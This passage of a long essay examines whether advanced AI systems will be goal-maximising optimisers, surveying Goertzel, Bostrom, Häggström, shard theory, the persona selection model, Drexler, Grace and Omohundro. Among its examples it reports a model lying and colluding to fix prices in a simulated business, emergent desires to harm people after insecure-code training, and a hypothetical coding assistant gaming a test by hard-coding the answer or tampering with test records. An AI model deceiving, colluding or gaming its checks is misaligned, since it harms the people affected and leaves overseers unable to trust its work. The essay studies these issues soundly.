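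Their examples include brains, beehives, human societies and slime moulds. In some slime moulds, single-celled amoebae live separately until food runs short. They then signal to one another, gather, and form a body that crawls away and releases spores. No amoeba needs to have the goal of forming that body. But natural selection shaped the signals, so the slime mould is an optimised system and not a clear case of intelligence without optimisation.

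On this account, goals arise only once an individual exists, because only then are some states of the world better for it than others. Goertzel expects an open-ended intelligence to pursue many goals, invent new ones, and sometimes suddenly give up one it has long cherished. It may also merge with parts of its surroundings, which would change what counts as "the system".

Goertzel's *Open-Ended Motivations for AGIs, Humans and Beyond* describes how a system's goal could change in the middle of a decision. A system that maximises expected reward averages an action's good and bad outcomes into a single number. Goertzel suggests that a system could instead keep the good and bad scenarios separate and learn from both. Suppose a drug greatly helps half the patients who take it and harms the other half just as much. The average benefit is zero, but a doctor who asks what distinguishes the two groups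 may find a way to give the drug only to those it helps. An ordinary maximiser would also look for that difference if finding it was worth the effort. Under Goertzel's proposal, what the system learns could also change what it counts as a reward.

### Growing up

Goertzel sums up the theory in two drives. Individuation, in his version, mainly means surviving as a distinct individual in unpredictable conditions with limited resources. Self-transcendence means growing into something the earlier system could not have understood. If a system keeps doing this, each version creates the next with only a crude idea of what it will be like.

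An observer therefore generally can't predict what goals such a system will appear to have after its next transformation, even though they can often look back and identify goals that it was implicitly pursuing.

In his 2015 review, Goertzel took a growing child as his model and argued that a developing mind not only gains skills and gets better at achieving its goals but also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. A girl who wants every plastic dinosaur in the shop at five will probably give her dinosaurs away at ten, worry about her friends' opinions at 15 and want to be a nurse at 20. If she simply maximised dinosaurs, she would use her growing intelligence to get more of them. Goertzel attributes such changes to what the child has already become, to genes that take effect only at certain stages, and to what she learns from other people and the physical world. He thinks that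 an AI built to go on maximising its original goals would never develop in this sense.

The girl's parents could have predicted a good deal of this, because they have seen other children grow up. That doesn't contradict Goertzel, who says only that development is unpredictable to the developing mind and to simpler systems around it. Nobody has watched a superintelligence develop, so humans would be closer to the five-year-old's position than to her parents'.

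The example is also less helpful to him because children's interests change in a fairly regular order. Evolution shaped how children develop, and nothing similar has shaped the development of AI systems. A 2016 forum reply to Goertzel's review argued that a child who matures into an adult preserves certain values, and that most ways of changing a mind would be more like growing a tumour. Biological mechanisms mostly distinguish healthy growth from tumours, which makes healthy development look easier than it is.

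### Which goals go with which minds

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel proposed an "interdependency thesis" as an alternative to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. Goertzel claimed that in the actual world each level of intelligence makes some final goals much more likely than others, but he did not yet have a theory to support this view.

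Both claims can be true, just as almost any first name could go with almost any surname even though the two are strongly correlated in practice. Defenders of Bostrom's thesis agree that it is only about what is possible. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an explanation of the idea, says that the space of possible designs contains AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice, and that the thesis doesn't cover which of them anyone would want to build. Armstrong similarly argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical models and as physical systems. Goertzel finds such possibilities uninteresting, and pointed out that nobody worries about a person's head spontaneously turning into a three-headed robotic chicken, though the laws of thermodynamics allow it.

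Bostrom has accepted that some combinations of intelligence and goals are unstable. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) quotes his remark that a self-modifying mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. Goertzel needs much more than this, because a desire for paperclips, unlike a desire to be stupid, is not self-defeating.

Bostrom had also written that it was possible to build a superintelligence that valued only calculating the decimals of pi, and that this was probably easier than giving a machine humane values. Goertzel replied that calculating pi doesn't need a superintelligence, so a system built for it and connected to the real world would very likely end up with a less idiotic goal. A reader answered that plenty of people are obsessed with pi. They prove theorems about it, invent faster algorithms and build special computers to calculate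 it. Their work is good evidence that a simple subject can occupy a great deal of intelligence, but these people care about other things too.

In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Goertzel argued that their main philosophical mistake was to treat intelligence as pure mathematical optimisation, cut off from the bodily, social and other experience that shapes actual minds. As evidence, he noted that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also tend to be more compassionate, and that humans extend their compassion further than most other mammals. He also thought language models show that intelligence and values are intertwined, partly because developers can influence the models' behaviour through training.

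Neither observation supports him very well. Mammals depend on their parents when young, which could explain much of their warmth regardless of their intelligence. AI systems have no such history. The evidence from language models may even favour Bostrom. If developers can train a model to have different values without changing its abilities much, then one level of intelligence is compatible with a range of values.

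In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an episode of the podcast *Doom Debates!* released on 19 May 2026, Liron Shapira pressed Goertzel on this point. Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but agreed that an extremely intelligent system with distasteful values is probably possible. He was less sure whether such systems make up a large share of possible designs, and said that what matters is what people will actually build. He argued that people will not choose a mind at random, just as his own children are not random children.

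Goertzel also admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence with nasty initial values would probably become compassionate. This weakens the interdependency thesis, because if high intelligence strongly favoured compassion, a nasty system should tend to become kinder as it became more intelligent. He relies mainly on the initial goals and upbringing that people give the system, which could vary widely. He can still maintain that a superintelligence is unlikely to have a *stupid* goal, since a nasty goal can be as complicated as a kind one.

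### Thinking about one's own goal

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that an intelligent system could notice that its goal is a poor one. In their view, a superintelligence would be better than humans at everything, including ethical reasoning, so it should be able to see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and change its goal.

Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that comparing goals requires a standard. A paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead will judge both goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because maximising paperclips is still its goal. In most situations it will therefore keep that goal, as Bostrom also argued.

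An optimiser sometimes has reason to abandon its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximiser complies, the other AI will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser expects there to be more paperclips if it complies, so it changes its goal.

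The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had that goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper standard. He later acknowledged that this answer is a bit circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. He thought this assumption could fail if three claims that philosophers dispute are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them.

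Goertzel's argument doesn't depend on any of them. Häggström's argument covers changes that a system chooses after comparing goals, but the girl's interests shifted from dinosaurs to nursing as she grew, not because she compared the two and chose nursing. Goertzel expects the goals of AI systems to change in a similar way, through processes that serve no particular goal. The natural reply is that a superintelligence would foresee such changes and prevent them, since its present goal gives it a reason to. Whether it could do so depends on how well it can control its own development.

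Häggström also describes the disagreement using a picture he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which a self-revising system's goal is a point moving through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could come to rest almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and follows one true morality, it can come to rest in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of resting places, or none. Goertzel's open-ended intelligence comes closest to having none.

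### Whether goals survive deep change

Goertzel's work contains arguments for both answers. In 2015 he argued that competition would favour systems that give up their goals. An AI that can design any successor it likes has more options than a rival whose successors must share its identity and utility function, so its successor will probably be more powerful. According to the 2016 forum reply, this might be true at first, but an AI that doesn't care about continuity will soon edit itself out of existence, so before long the survivors will be those that do care. Both arguments depend on fierce competition between AIs, which Goertzel thought unlikely.

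By 2024 Goertzel was looking for ways to make goals last. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposed giving AI systems goals about how their other goals may change. A stability metagoal directs the system to keep its main goals much the same, while a moderation metagoal lets them change only gradually.

For stability, Goertzel uses a theorem about contractions. A contraction is a rule that always brings two points closer together by at least some fixed proportion:

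d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y), with c less than 1

Here F is the rule and d is the distance between two points. If you keep applying the rule in a suitable space, you approach a single point that the rule leaves unchanged. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over the states of a whole AI system, but the idea can be shown with one number, such as the weight a system gives to one of its goals. Suppose each self-modification halves the weight and then adds 5. A weight of 2 becomes 6, then 8, 9 and 9.5, and keeps getting closer to 10. A weight of 18 becomes 14, then 12 and 11, and also approaches 10.

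The weight settles at a different value from the one it started with. The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that the rule leads to a particular goal, so a designer who wants to preserve that goal must make sure it does.

The moderation metagoal sets a limit, k, on how far the goals may move in a given period. This restricts how fast they change more than how far they eventually move. If k is 1, the goals could move almost 100 units in 100 periods. Goertzel assumes that the system stays within a bounded region, but the region could be large. In the most flexible version, the metagoal and even the measure of distance can change too, provided they change gradually.

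To stay within the limits, the system searches through possible changes to itself and rejects those that would make it drift too far. Goertzel describes this as a form of global optimisation. A system that searches this way, using a standard it represents internally, is an optimiser in the structural sense. So his method for keeping open-ended growth under control depends on optimisation, which he expects a superintelligence to outgrow. However, he expects real systems to use metagoals flexibly, and to set them aside if survival or growth seems impossible otherwise. He presents the mathematics as a sketch, without full proofs.

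In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel said he had since convinced himself mathematically that a system above some threshold of intelligence could, with high probability, keep beneficial goals while modifying itself. Such a system could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He had not been able to show this for a system only just as intelligent as a human. His team had already seen a small version of the problem in OmegaClaw, an AI agent that can rewrite its own code as it runs. It occasionally disabled itself, so the team now has it test changes on a copy first.

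This result fits badly with Goertzel's view that we will learn little about a superintelligence from its goals. If a compassionate system stays compassionate through every upgrade, its concern for sentient beings will remain one of the most useful things to know about it, however strange it becomes. He could answer that compassion is more an attitude than an outcome to maximise, and that it would still not explain most of what the system does.

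Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, has argued separately that a very capable mind will change deeply and still pursue goals strongly. Such a mind needs a source of new knowledge, which he thinks will involve changes to its most basic parts. Powerful goals will also act on all those parts. As a result, nothing in the mind, including its goals, will last unless something actively keeps it there.

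Benson-Tilsen considers a program that assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data arrives. The probabilities keep changing while the updating rule seems permanent, but he doubts that the rule would be permanent in a highly capable mind. The program might rewrite itself so that the items its programmers had labelled "hypotheses" were no longer the hypotheses it was really considering. The same could happen to a component labelled "utility function". In his view, nobody can write down a mind's true agency.

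One respondent doubted that an extremely capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up. Benson-Tilsen said he had no idea how the process would end, but guessed that whatever ultimately determines the mind's effects would become stable in some important sense. His argument supports Goertzel's claim that human concepts will not explain most of a superintelligence's internal structure. It does not support the claim that such a mind may not be optimising anything, since a mind whose workings nobody can write down could still push very hard towards particular outcomes.

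### Is self-transcendence just another objective?

Goertzel's theory makes a different prediction from Bostrom's. If Bostrom is right, somebody who knows a system's final goal should usually be able to say what it will be aiming at after many upgrades. If Goertzel is right, that forecast should get worse with each major transformation, although an observer will often be able to find a fitting goal afterwards. Researchers could test this on modest self-modifying systems by writing down the goal before each round of changes and checking how well it predicts later behaviour. A single failed forecast wouldn't be decisive, because a defender of Bostrom could say, as Häggström did to Lindenfors, that the observer had misidentified the goal. But repeated failures would make that defence look ad hoc.

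It is harder to tell whether self-transcendence is itself a goal. In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel says "the core goal" of every open-ended intelligence is to individuate and self-transcend at the same time, and its other goals tend to be subgoals of these two. This looks very much like a final goal with instrumental goals beneath it.

Goertzel thinks the aim of remaining an individual while transforming oneself is unusual because it contradicts itself. A system needs to be a strong individual to transform itself radically, but a radical transformation threatens the individual. He therefore suggests reasoning about this aim in a paraconsistent logic, which can accept some contradictions without implying that every statement is true. But conflicting goals are ordinary. Someone who wants to drive home quickly and safely can still rank the possible journeys.

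To rank outcomes by self-transcendence, an observer would need some measure of growth. Goertzel suggests assessing a chain of successive systems by the complexity of their environment and of their interactions with it. If that is the right measure, a system that reliably raises its score is an optimiser in the behavioural sense, and it optimises complexity. If no fixed measure will do, because each new version of the system decides for itself what counts as growth, then self-transcendence is not an ordinary objective. But the two drives together then rule out very little, because staying the same counts as individuation and any change counts as self-transcendence.

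Goertzel's objection to other people's theories also applies to the drives. In 2015 he suspected that the idea of self-preservation was borrowed from humans and other living things, and that very advanced systems might leave it far behind. Yet individuation, as he explains it, is essentially survival. A dog could also have worked out that humans try to stay alive and that their young grow up.

The theory does exclude a paperclip maximiser, but only by definition, so it doesn't show that such a machine is impossible to build. Goertzel argues that turning the universe into paperclips would destroy the system's own individuality, so the system would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence.

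The 2016 forum reply raised a more general doubt about whether one could get rid of optimisation without also getting rid of preferences, unless "optimisation" meant something very narrow. This is a serious problem for the view that a superintelligence will not optimise at all, because a system without preferences would have no reason to use its intelligence in one way rather than another.

Goertzel can avoid the problem by limiting his claim to long periods. A superintelligence might spend ten years covering the Moon with telescopes, lose interest, and spend the next ten taking them apart to build something that no human understands. It would choose effective plans and overcome obstacles in both decades, so it would be an optimiser throughout. But a description of its goal written at the start would be right for only the first ten years.

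He seems willing to accept this much. When Shapira asked whether the measured optimisation power of AI systems would keep rising exponentially without being their focus, Goertzel said "Sure". He added that he could also beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at their playground games, but that this didn't really sum up what he had achieved in his life.

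## The view that systems shaped by optimisation need not be optimisers

Goertzel expects a superintelligence to outgrow any description of it in terms of goals. Other critics accept that training is an optimisation process but deny that it must produce an optimiser, since a system's purpose can differ from its goal and it may have no goal at all. They also think people can understand such a system well enough with everyday ideas like habits, characters and services.

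A programming job shows how their accounts differ. Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to fix a failing test in its online shop's program. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the answer. This one checks that the total tax on three items, at 33.4p each, is £1.00 (100.2p rounded to the nearest penny). The program returns 99p because it rounds the tax on each item to 33p before adding. The assistant could make the program add first and then round. It could insert a line that returns £1.00 whenever these three items appear, which would make the test pass but leave the fault in place. It could also tamper with the software that records whether tests pass.

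An optimiser would choose the option that best served its goal, so anyone who knew the goal could predict the choice. The critics expect the choices of a system shaped by optimisation to depend on other things.

### Rewards that form habits

Developers train such assistants partly by reinforcement learning. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that what this training does is distinct from what the agent wants. The reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust the network's weights, making whatever computations led to the rewarded action more likely to recur in similar situations. The network doesn't need to represent the number or care about it for this to happen. On Turner's account, textbooks blur the distinction when they describe reinforcement learning, as they usually do, as teaching an agent to maximise reward, which suggests that a well-trained agent will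 want reward.

Turner imagined a trainer who presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then its training has given it an interest in tidying rather than in the button. It even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so might train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

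Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into the bin. Theorems show that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward if the agent keeps trying every action, but a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Training doesn't reinforce actions that the agent never tries, just as people who never try an extremely rewarding drug don't become addicted to it.

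Turner was mainly discussing algorithms that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without planning ahead using a learned model of the world. Even this restricted claim is disputed. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about his argument, cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since conceded that he overlooked the fact that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

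His argument also leaves open the possibility that the robot is an optimiser whose goal is tidiness. The idea that a system will have many motives comes from shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), explains how the theory applies to people. Seeing a friend smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The person gradually acquires a motive to do friendly things, which is active only in some situations.

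A shard is a motive of this kind. *Shard Theory*, an introduction to the research programme, defines shards as computations that steer behaviour and become active in particular contexts, in brains or in artificial networks. When several are active, each adds weight to particular plans. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced an interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would resemble "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

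Training might leave the programming assistant with one shard for tracing errors to their causes, another for keeping changes small and a third for making error messages disappear. If the cause is easy to find, the first will probably prevail and the assistant will correct the rounding. After ten failed attempts, the third may prevail and the assistant will insert the special line. Each shard could involve some planning, but knowing what activates each one would be more useful for predicting the assistant's choice than looking for one goal behind them all.

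Some research on reinforcement learning fits this view. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning led a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies it had already met in earlier training. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed how often a model used its existing strategies, which improved performance on some tasks but suppressed strategies that other tasks needed. However, these strategies are methods for solving problems, and an agent with a single goal would also use different methods for different problems.

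### Characters in a story

A language model may also show goals without having any of its own. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, argued that a model trained to predict text is better understood as a simulator than as an agent. The model can continue a tyrant's speech or a saint's, and on this view any goals belong to the character speaking.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. By predicting vast amounts of text, it learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

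The theory explains some results that would otherwise be surprising. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Somebody who slips security flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask for insecure code, training on the same answers didn't have this wider effect, because a helpful character would also write insecure code if asked.

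Claude Opus 4 has played the character of a paperclip maximiser. Marks and colleagues started a response for the model with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and let it continue. It said the goal was to make paperclips. The researchers find it extremely implausible that the model's training rewarded this goal, and think it came from stories about dangerous AI.

To predict what the programming assistant will do, we should therefore ask what sort of character it is playing. A conscientious programmer would correct the rounding and perhaps check the shop's other totals. If developers rewarded the special line during training, they might make the Assistant more like a cheat in general, and so affect conversations that have nothing to do with programming. Shard theory could allow for such a wider change, but the persona theory gives a more specific reason to expect it.

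A character can still be an optimiser. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profit of a simulated business, it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. The persona theory can explain where such behaviour comes from even though the behaviour is directed at a goal. The more important question for the theory is whether the network also has goals that don't belong to any character.

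Marks and colleagues consider a range of answers. At one extreme, the network has strange goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles a simulation engine that has no goals for what the characters do. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose that training rewards keeping users engaged, and the network learns to change character whenever a user seems to be losing interest. None of the characters needs to care about engagement, but the system as a whole will tend to produce it. It would be an optimiser in the behavioural sense, at least in situations like those in training.

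One experiment counts against the simplest version of the simulation engine view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In 50 variants of the experiment, the model before its Assistant training typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences seem to affect text that isn't supposed to come from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles how much of the behaviour comes from characters.

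They also point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples. Such a network has no characters to draw on, so its pursuit of victory must have another source. More reinforcement learning could similarly give a language model goals that don't belong to any of its characters. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, treats this as an open question. A comment on the forum version, *The persona selection model*, raises the possibility that more reinforcement learning will distort the existing character instead of selecting a new one. Developers greatly increased this kind of training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues didn't find the theory any less useful for predicting behaviour that year.

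### Services with limited jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether a superintelligence has to be a single agent and proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services. His main example is translation. A translation system could use superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its only job is to turn one text into another, and the job ends when the translation is done. If developers optimise the system for quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only for translation. In this case, stronger optimisation makes the system more specialised and gives it no reason to plan for the rest of the world.

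Drexler pointed out that if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligent system could have the goal of completing one short task. A system with that goal would have little reason to protect itself or acquire resources. It wouldn't need to improve itself either, because a separate service could develop and test its replacement.

Drexler argued that many services working together need not amount to one powerful agent, because there is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into a single utility function, and because people can make services compete. In the online shop, one service might find the faulty code and a second propose repairs. A third would look for purchases that make each repair fail, and a programmer would make the final choice. If the second service proposed the special line, the third would do its job by exposing the fault with a different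 set of items. Neither service would lose anything by stopping when the job was finished.

The whole arrangement might still be an optimising system by Flint's definition, because the services could produce another repair if somebody deleted the first. But this target lasts only as long as the company keeps asking for repairs, so it gives the services no reason to resist being switched off.

Drexler shows that superintelligent abilities don't require an agent with broad goals, but people may build one anyway. He presented his account partly as a description of how AI was developing and partly as a recommendation. He accepted that people would want systems that plan and act in the world, and that a combination of services could form an agent, whether or not anyone intended it. Coding assistants already search a program for information, change the code and run the tests in one process. Leaving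 the whole job to one system is convenient, and each additional responsibility makes that system less like Drexler's translator.

### Pursuing a goal without maximising it

Even a system that does the whole job may not pursue its goal very hard. Grace (2022) pointed out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that "goal-directed" can mean several things. The kind of goal-directedness that makes an AI system useful may not be the kind that would make it try to control the universe.

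Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without always choosing the best way to achieve it. Every physical agent is one, because perfect maximisation would take too much computing, but some come much closer to perfect maximisation than others. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. Something much closer to a maximiser would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to hold the room at that temperature.

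A "weak pseudo-agent" can be useful while still being far from this extreme. Grace imagines a machine that tidies a house using a vast number of rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It reliably tidies the house in familiar conditions, but it doesn't look for new ways to do so, and none of its rules leads it to redesign itself. A similar programming assistant might have a rule to inspect the rounding whenever a total is a penny out, and another to undo any change that makes a second test fail. It would repair the shop's program, but it couldn't respond to a fault its rules didn't cover.

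Soares's argument about long tasks relies on this limitation. Grace accepts that buyers want systems that work out for themselves how to achieve an objective. But if strong maximisers tend to cause harm whenever their goals are slightly wrong, buyers will also want restraint. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. The most profitable assistant may therefore be one that investigates an unfamiliar fault but doesn't take over other people's computers to do so. Grace acknowledges that buyers might still choose more agency than is good for society, since other people would suffer some of the harm.

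An inconsistent system also won't necessarily become more consistent by trying to improve itself. Grace describes a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it doesn't always rate oranges above pears and decides to value the two equally. It now prefers bananas to oranges, but its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that changes like this are less common than changes that help, but doesn't know.

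Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, went further and argued that strictly pursuing one goal would make a system less intelligent. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences to compare. A 500-word answer, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. By the same calculation, even a 50-word repair to the shop's program could take 10²⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate all the possibilities in any of these cases.

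Heylighen argues that living things avoid this problem by using many "vicarious selectors", the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for internal mechanisms that do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the organism. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. People have many selectors that work partly independently, so someone may eat freely when hungry but remember the wish to lose weight when less hungry. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful because it helps people adapt to different circumstances and keeps any one concern from leading to extremes.

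He thinks language models have acquired something similar from human writing. They choose each step because it is plausible in context, and human values help determine what is plausible. A model might suggest new materials for a paperclip factory but would not suggest using people. A maximiser that ignored such values would have to consider an endless list of possible obstacles. It might replace wood with metal because of termites, then metal with concrete because of rust, and then have to worry about concrete rot.

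These figures are a good argument against exhaustive search, but optimisers don't need to search exhaustively. A conventional chess program examines a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and still chooses moves by how well they serve one goal. Heylighen accepts that heuristics can avoid the explosion, but says they tend to work only for particular kinds of problem. But a system could learn many heuristics, and it could deal with obstacles as they arise, without listing them all beforehand.

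His argument does show that any capable mind needs some way of deciding what to consider. The heuristics that do this in a chess program all serve the goal of winning, while those in a system trained on human writing may also reflect other preferences. But those preferences won't necessarily prevent harm. Businesses in human writing sometimes fix prices, so the system may treat price fixing as a plausible step too.

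### What long and varied training favours

The main reply to these critics is that training may unify a system even if it starts with many separate habits. In a training run of 10,000 attempts split equally among ten kinds of task, a habit that is useful for only one kind has at most 1,000 opportunities to earn reward. With 1,000 kinds, it has at most ten. A strategy that works for every kind, such as finding out what the grader checks and providing it, has up to 10,000 opportunities in both cases. Greater variety therefore favours the general strategy over specialised habits.

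*Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this idea in a mathematical toy model where reasoning about how to get reward competes with behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. The reasoning comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, and the variety needed grows roughly as a power of how rare the reasoning was before training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring what makes a trait spread during training. Arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and such measurements could help researchers test rival ones.

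Turner had noticed this possibility in 2022. If an agent learns to solve mazes and write sonnets, both tasks could strengthen an interest in reward, while each task would strengthen its own specialised habits only when the agent was training on it. He thought this didn't make an interest in reward the likely result, since training would also favour agents that simply did the rewarded activities.

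The reply also has to explain why the part that spreads should be a goal. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic is useful in many environments too, but being good at arithmetic isn't the same as seeking reward. The Assistant character could also spread, because it is present in nearly every task that developers use to train an assistant. It may have an early advantage as well, since in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, traits that are common before reinforcement learning tend to gain more from it. Varied training could therefore produce a more consistent character instead of a system that wants reward.

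However, specialised habits can develop into something more like planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and survive in simulated landscapes, using algorithms with no built-in planner. The agents learned to remember patches of food and showed signs of planning ahead. So we can't safely assume that a system trained by reward will remain a collection of simple responses.

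Researchers could test the reply by giving the assistant jobs in which its possible goals conflict. For example, they could change the shop's test to expect 99p when the program correctly returns £1.00. An assistant whose goal is to pass tests will put the rounding error back in, while one whose goal is a correct program will question the test. They could then vary things that shouldn't matter to either goal, such as the wording of the request or the number of earlier failures.

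The reply is right if one goal, written down in advance, predicts the assistant's choices across many unfamiliar jobs, and predicts them better as training becomes longer and more varied. Shard theory describes the assistant better if its choices keep changing with the wording or the number of failures while the consequences stay the same. The persona theory predicts that training the assistant to cheat on one kind of job also changes how it behaves in unrelated conversations. Early evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it increased during one training run, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the same effect in the open model Olmo 3.

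## When calling a system an optimiser says something testable

Testing whether one goal explains a system's choices is difficult, because an ingenious observer can find a goal to fit almost any behaviour. According to one influential argument, any system that can improve itself will end up maximising expected utility, whatever it was like at the start. This seemed to make the test unnecessary. Muehlhauser referred readers to the argument at the end of his exchange with Goertzel.

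### Removing wasteful preferences

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from economics, in which an agent has a utility function for its preferences and a separate set of probabilities for its beliefs. He claimed this would happen whether the system began as a neural network, a theorem prover or something else.

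Omohundro explained why in a talk the same year, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or energy. A system has a "vulnerability" if it sometimes wastes these resources by the standard of its own preferences. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove every vulnerability it finds, and he argued that a system with none left must behave like the rational agent in economics textbooks.

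Circular preferences are the simplest vulnerability. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and meets a trader who owns B and C:

1. It prefers C to A, so it hands over A and 1 unit and receives C.
2. It prefers B to C, so it hands over C and 1 unit and receives B.
3. It prefers A to B, so it hands over B and 1 unit and receives A.

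The agent has A again and is 3 units poorer. After 100 circuits it will have lost 300 units. Philosophers call this a money pump. The loss can also happen without a trader, as in Omohundro's example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and so wastes time and fuel driving in circles.

Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a shiny car bumper for hours. It came back every day for a month. Evolution corrects only the mistakes that animals actually make, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving system could look for its weaknesses in advance, so Omohundro expected the textbook model to describe AI systems much better than it describes people.

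### What the theorem proves

The textbook model rests on a coherence theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem uses four conditions, or axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
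- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 40% chance of X and a 60% chance of Z to a 40% chance of Y and a 60% chance of Z. The same holds for any other split.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, provided the chance of X is high enough. It also prefers Y to some gamble between X and Z in which the chance of X is low enough.

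An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

We can infer an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose A is the best outcome and C the worst, and give them utilities of 1 and 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B has a utility of 0.7. We can now predict that the agent will prefer B to a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, even if nobody has offered it that choice before. So the claim that an agent maximises expected utility is testable once an observer has fixed what A, B and C are.

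The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two ways to read such a result. One can start with utilities and work out what the agent should prefer, or start with preferences and derive utilities from them. On the second reading, the utility function is a compact summary of the agent's choices and may not correspond to anything inside the agent. A collection of heuristics could also satisfy the axioms. Omohundro's prediction about architecture therefore goes further than the theorem, which at most supports the behavioural sense of "optimiser".

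### A robot that only twitches

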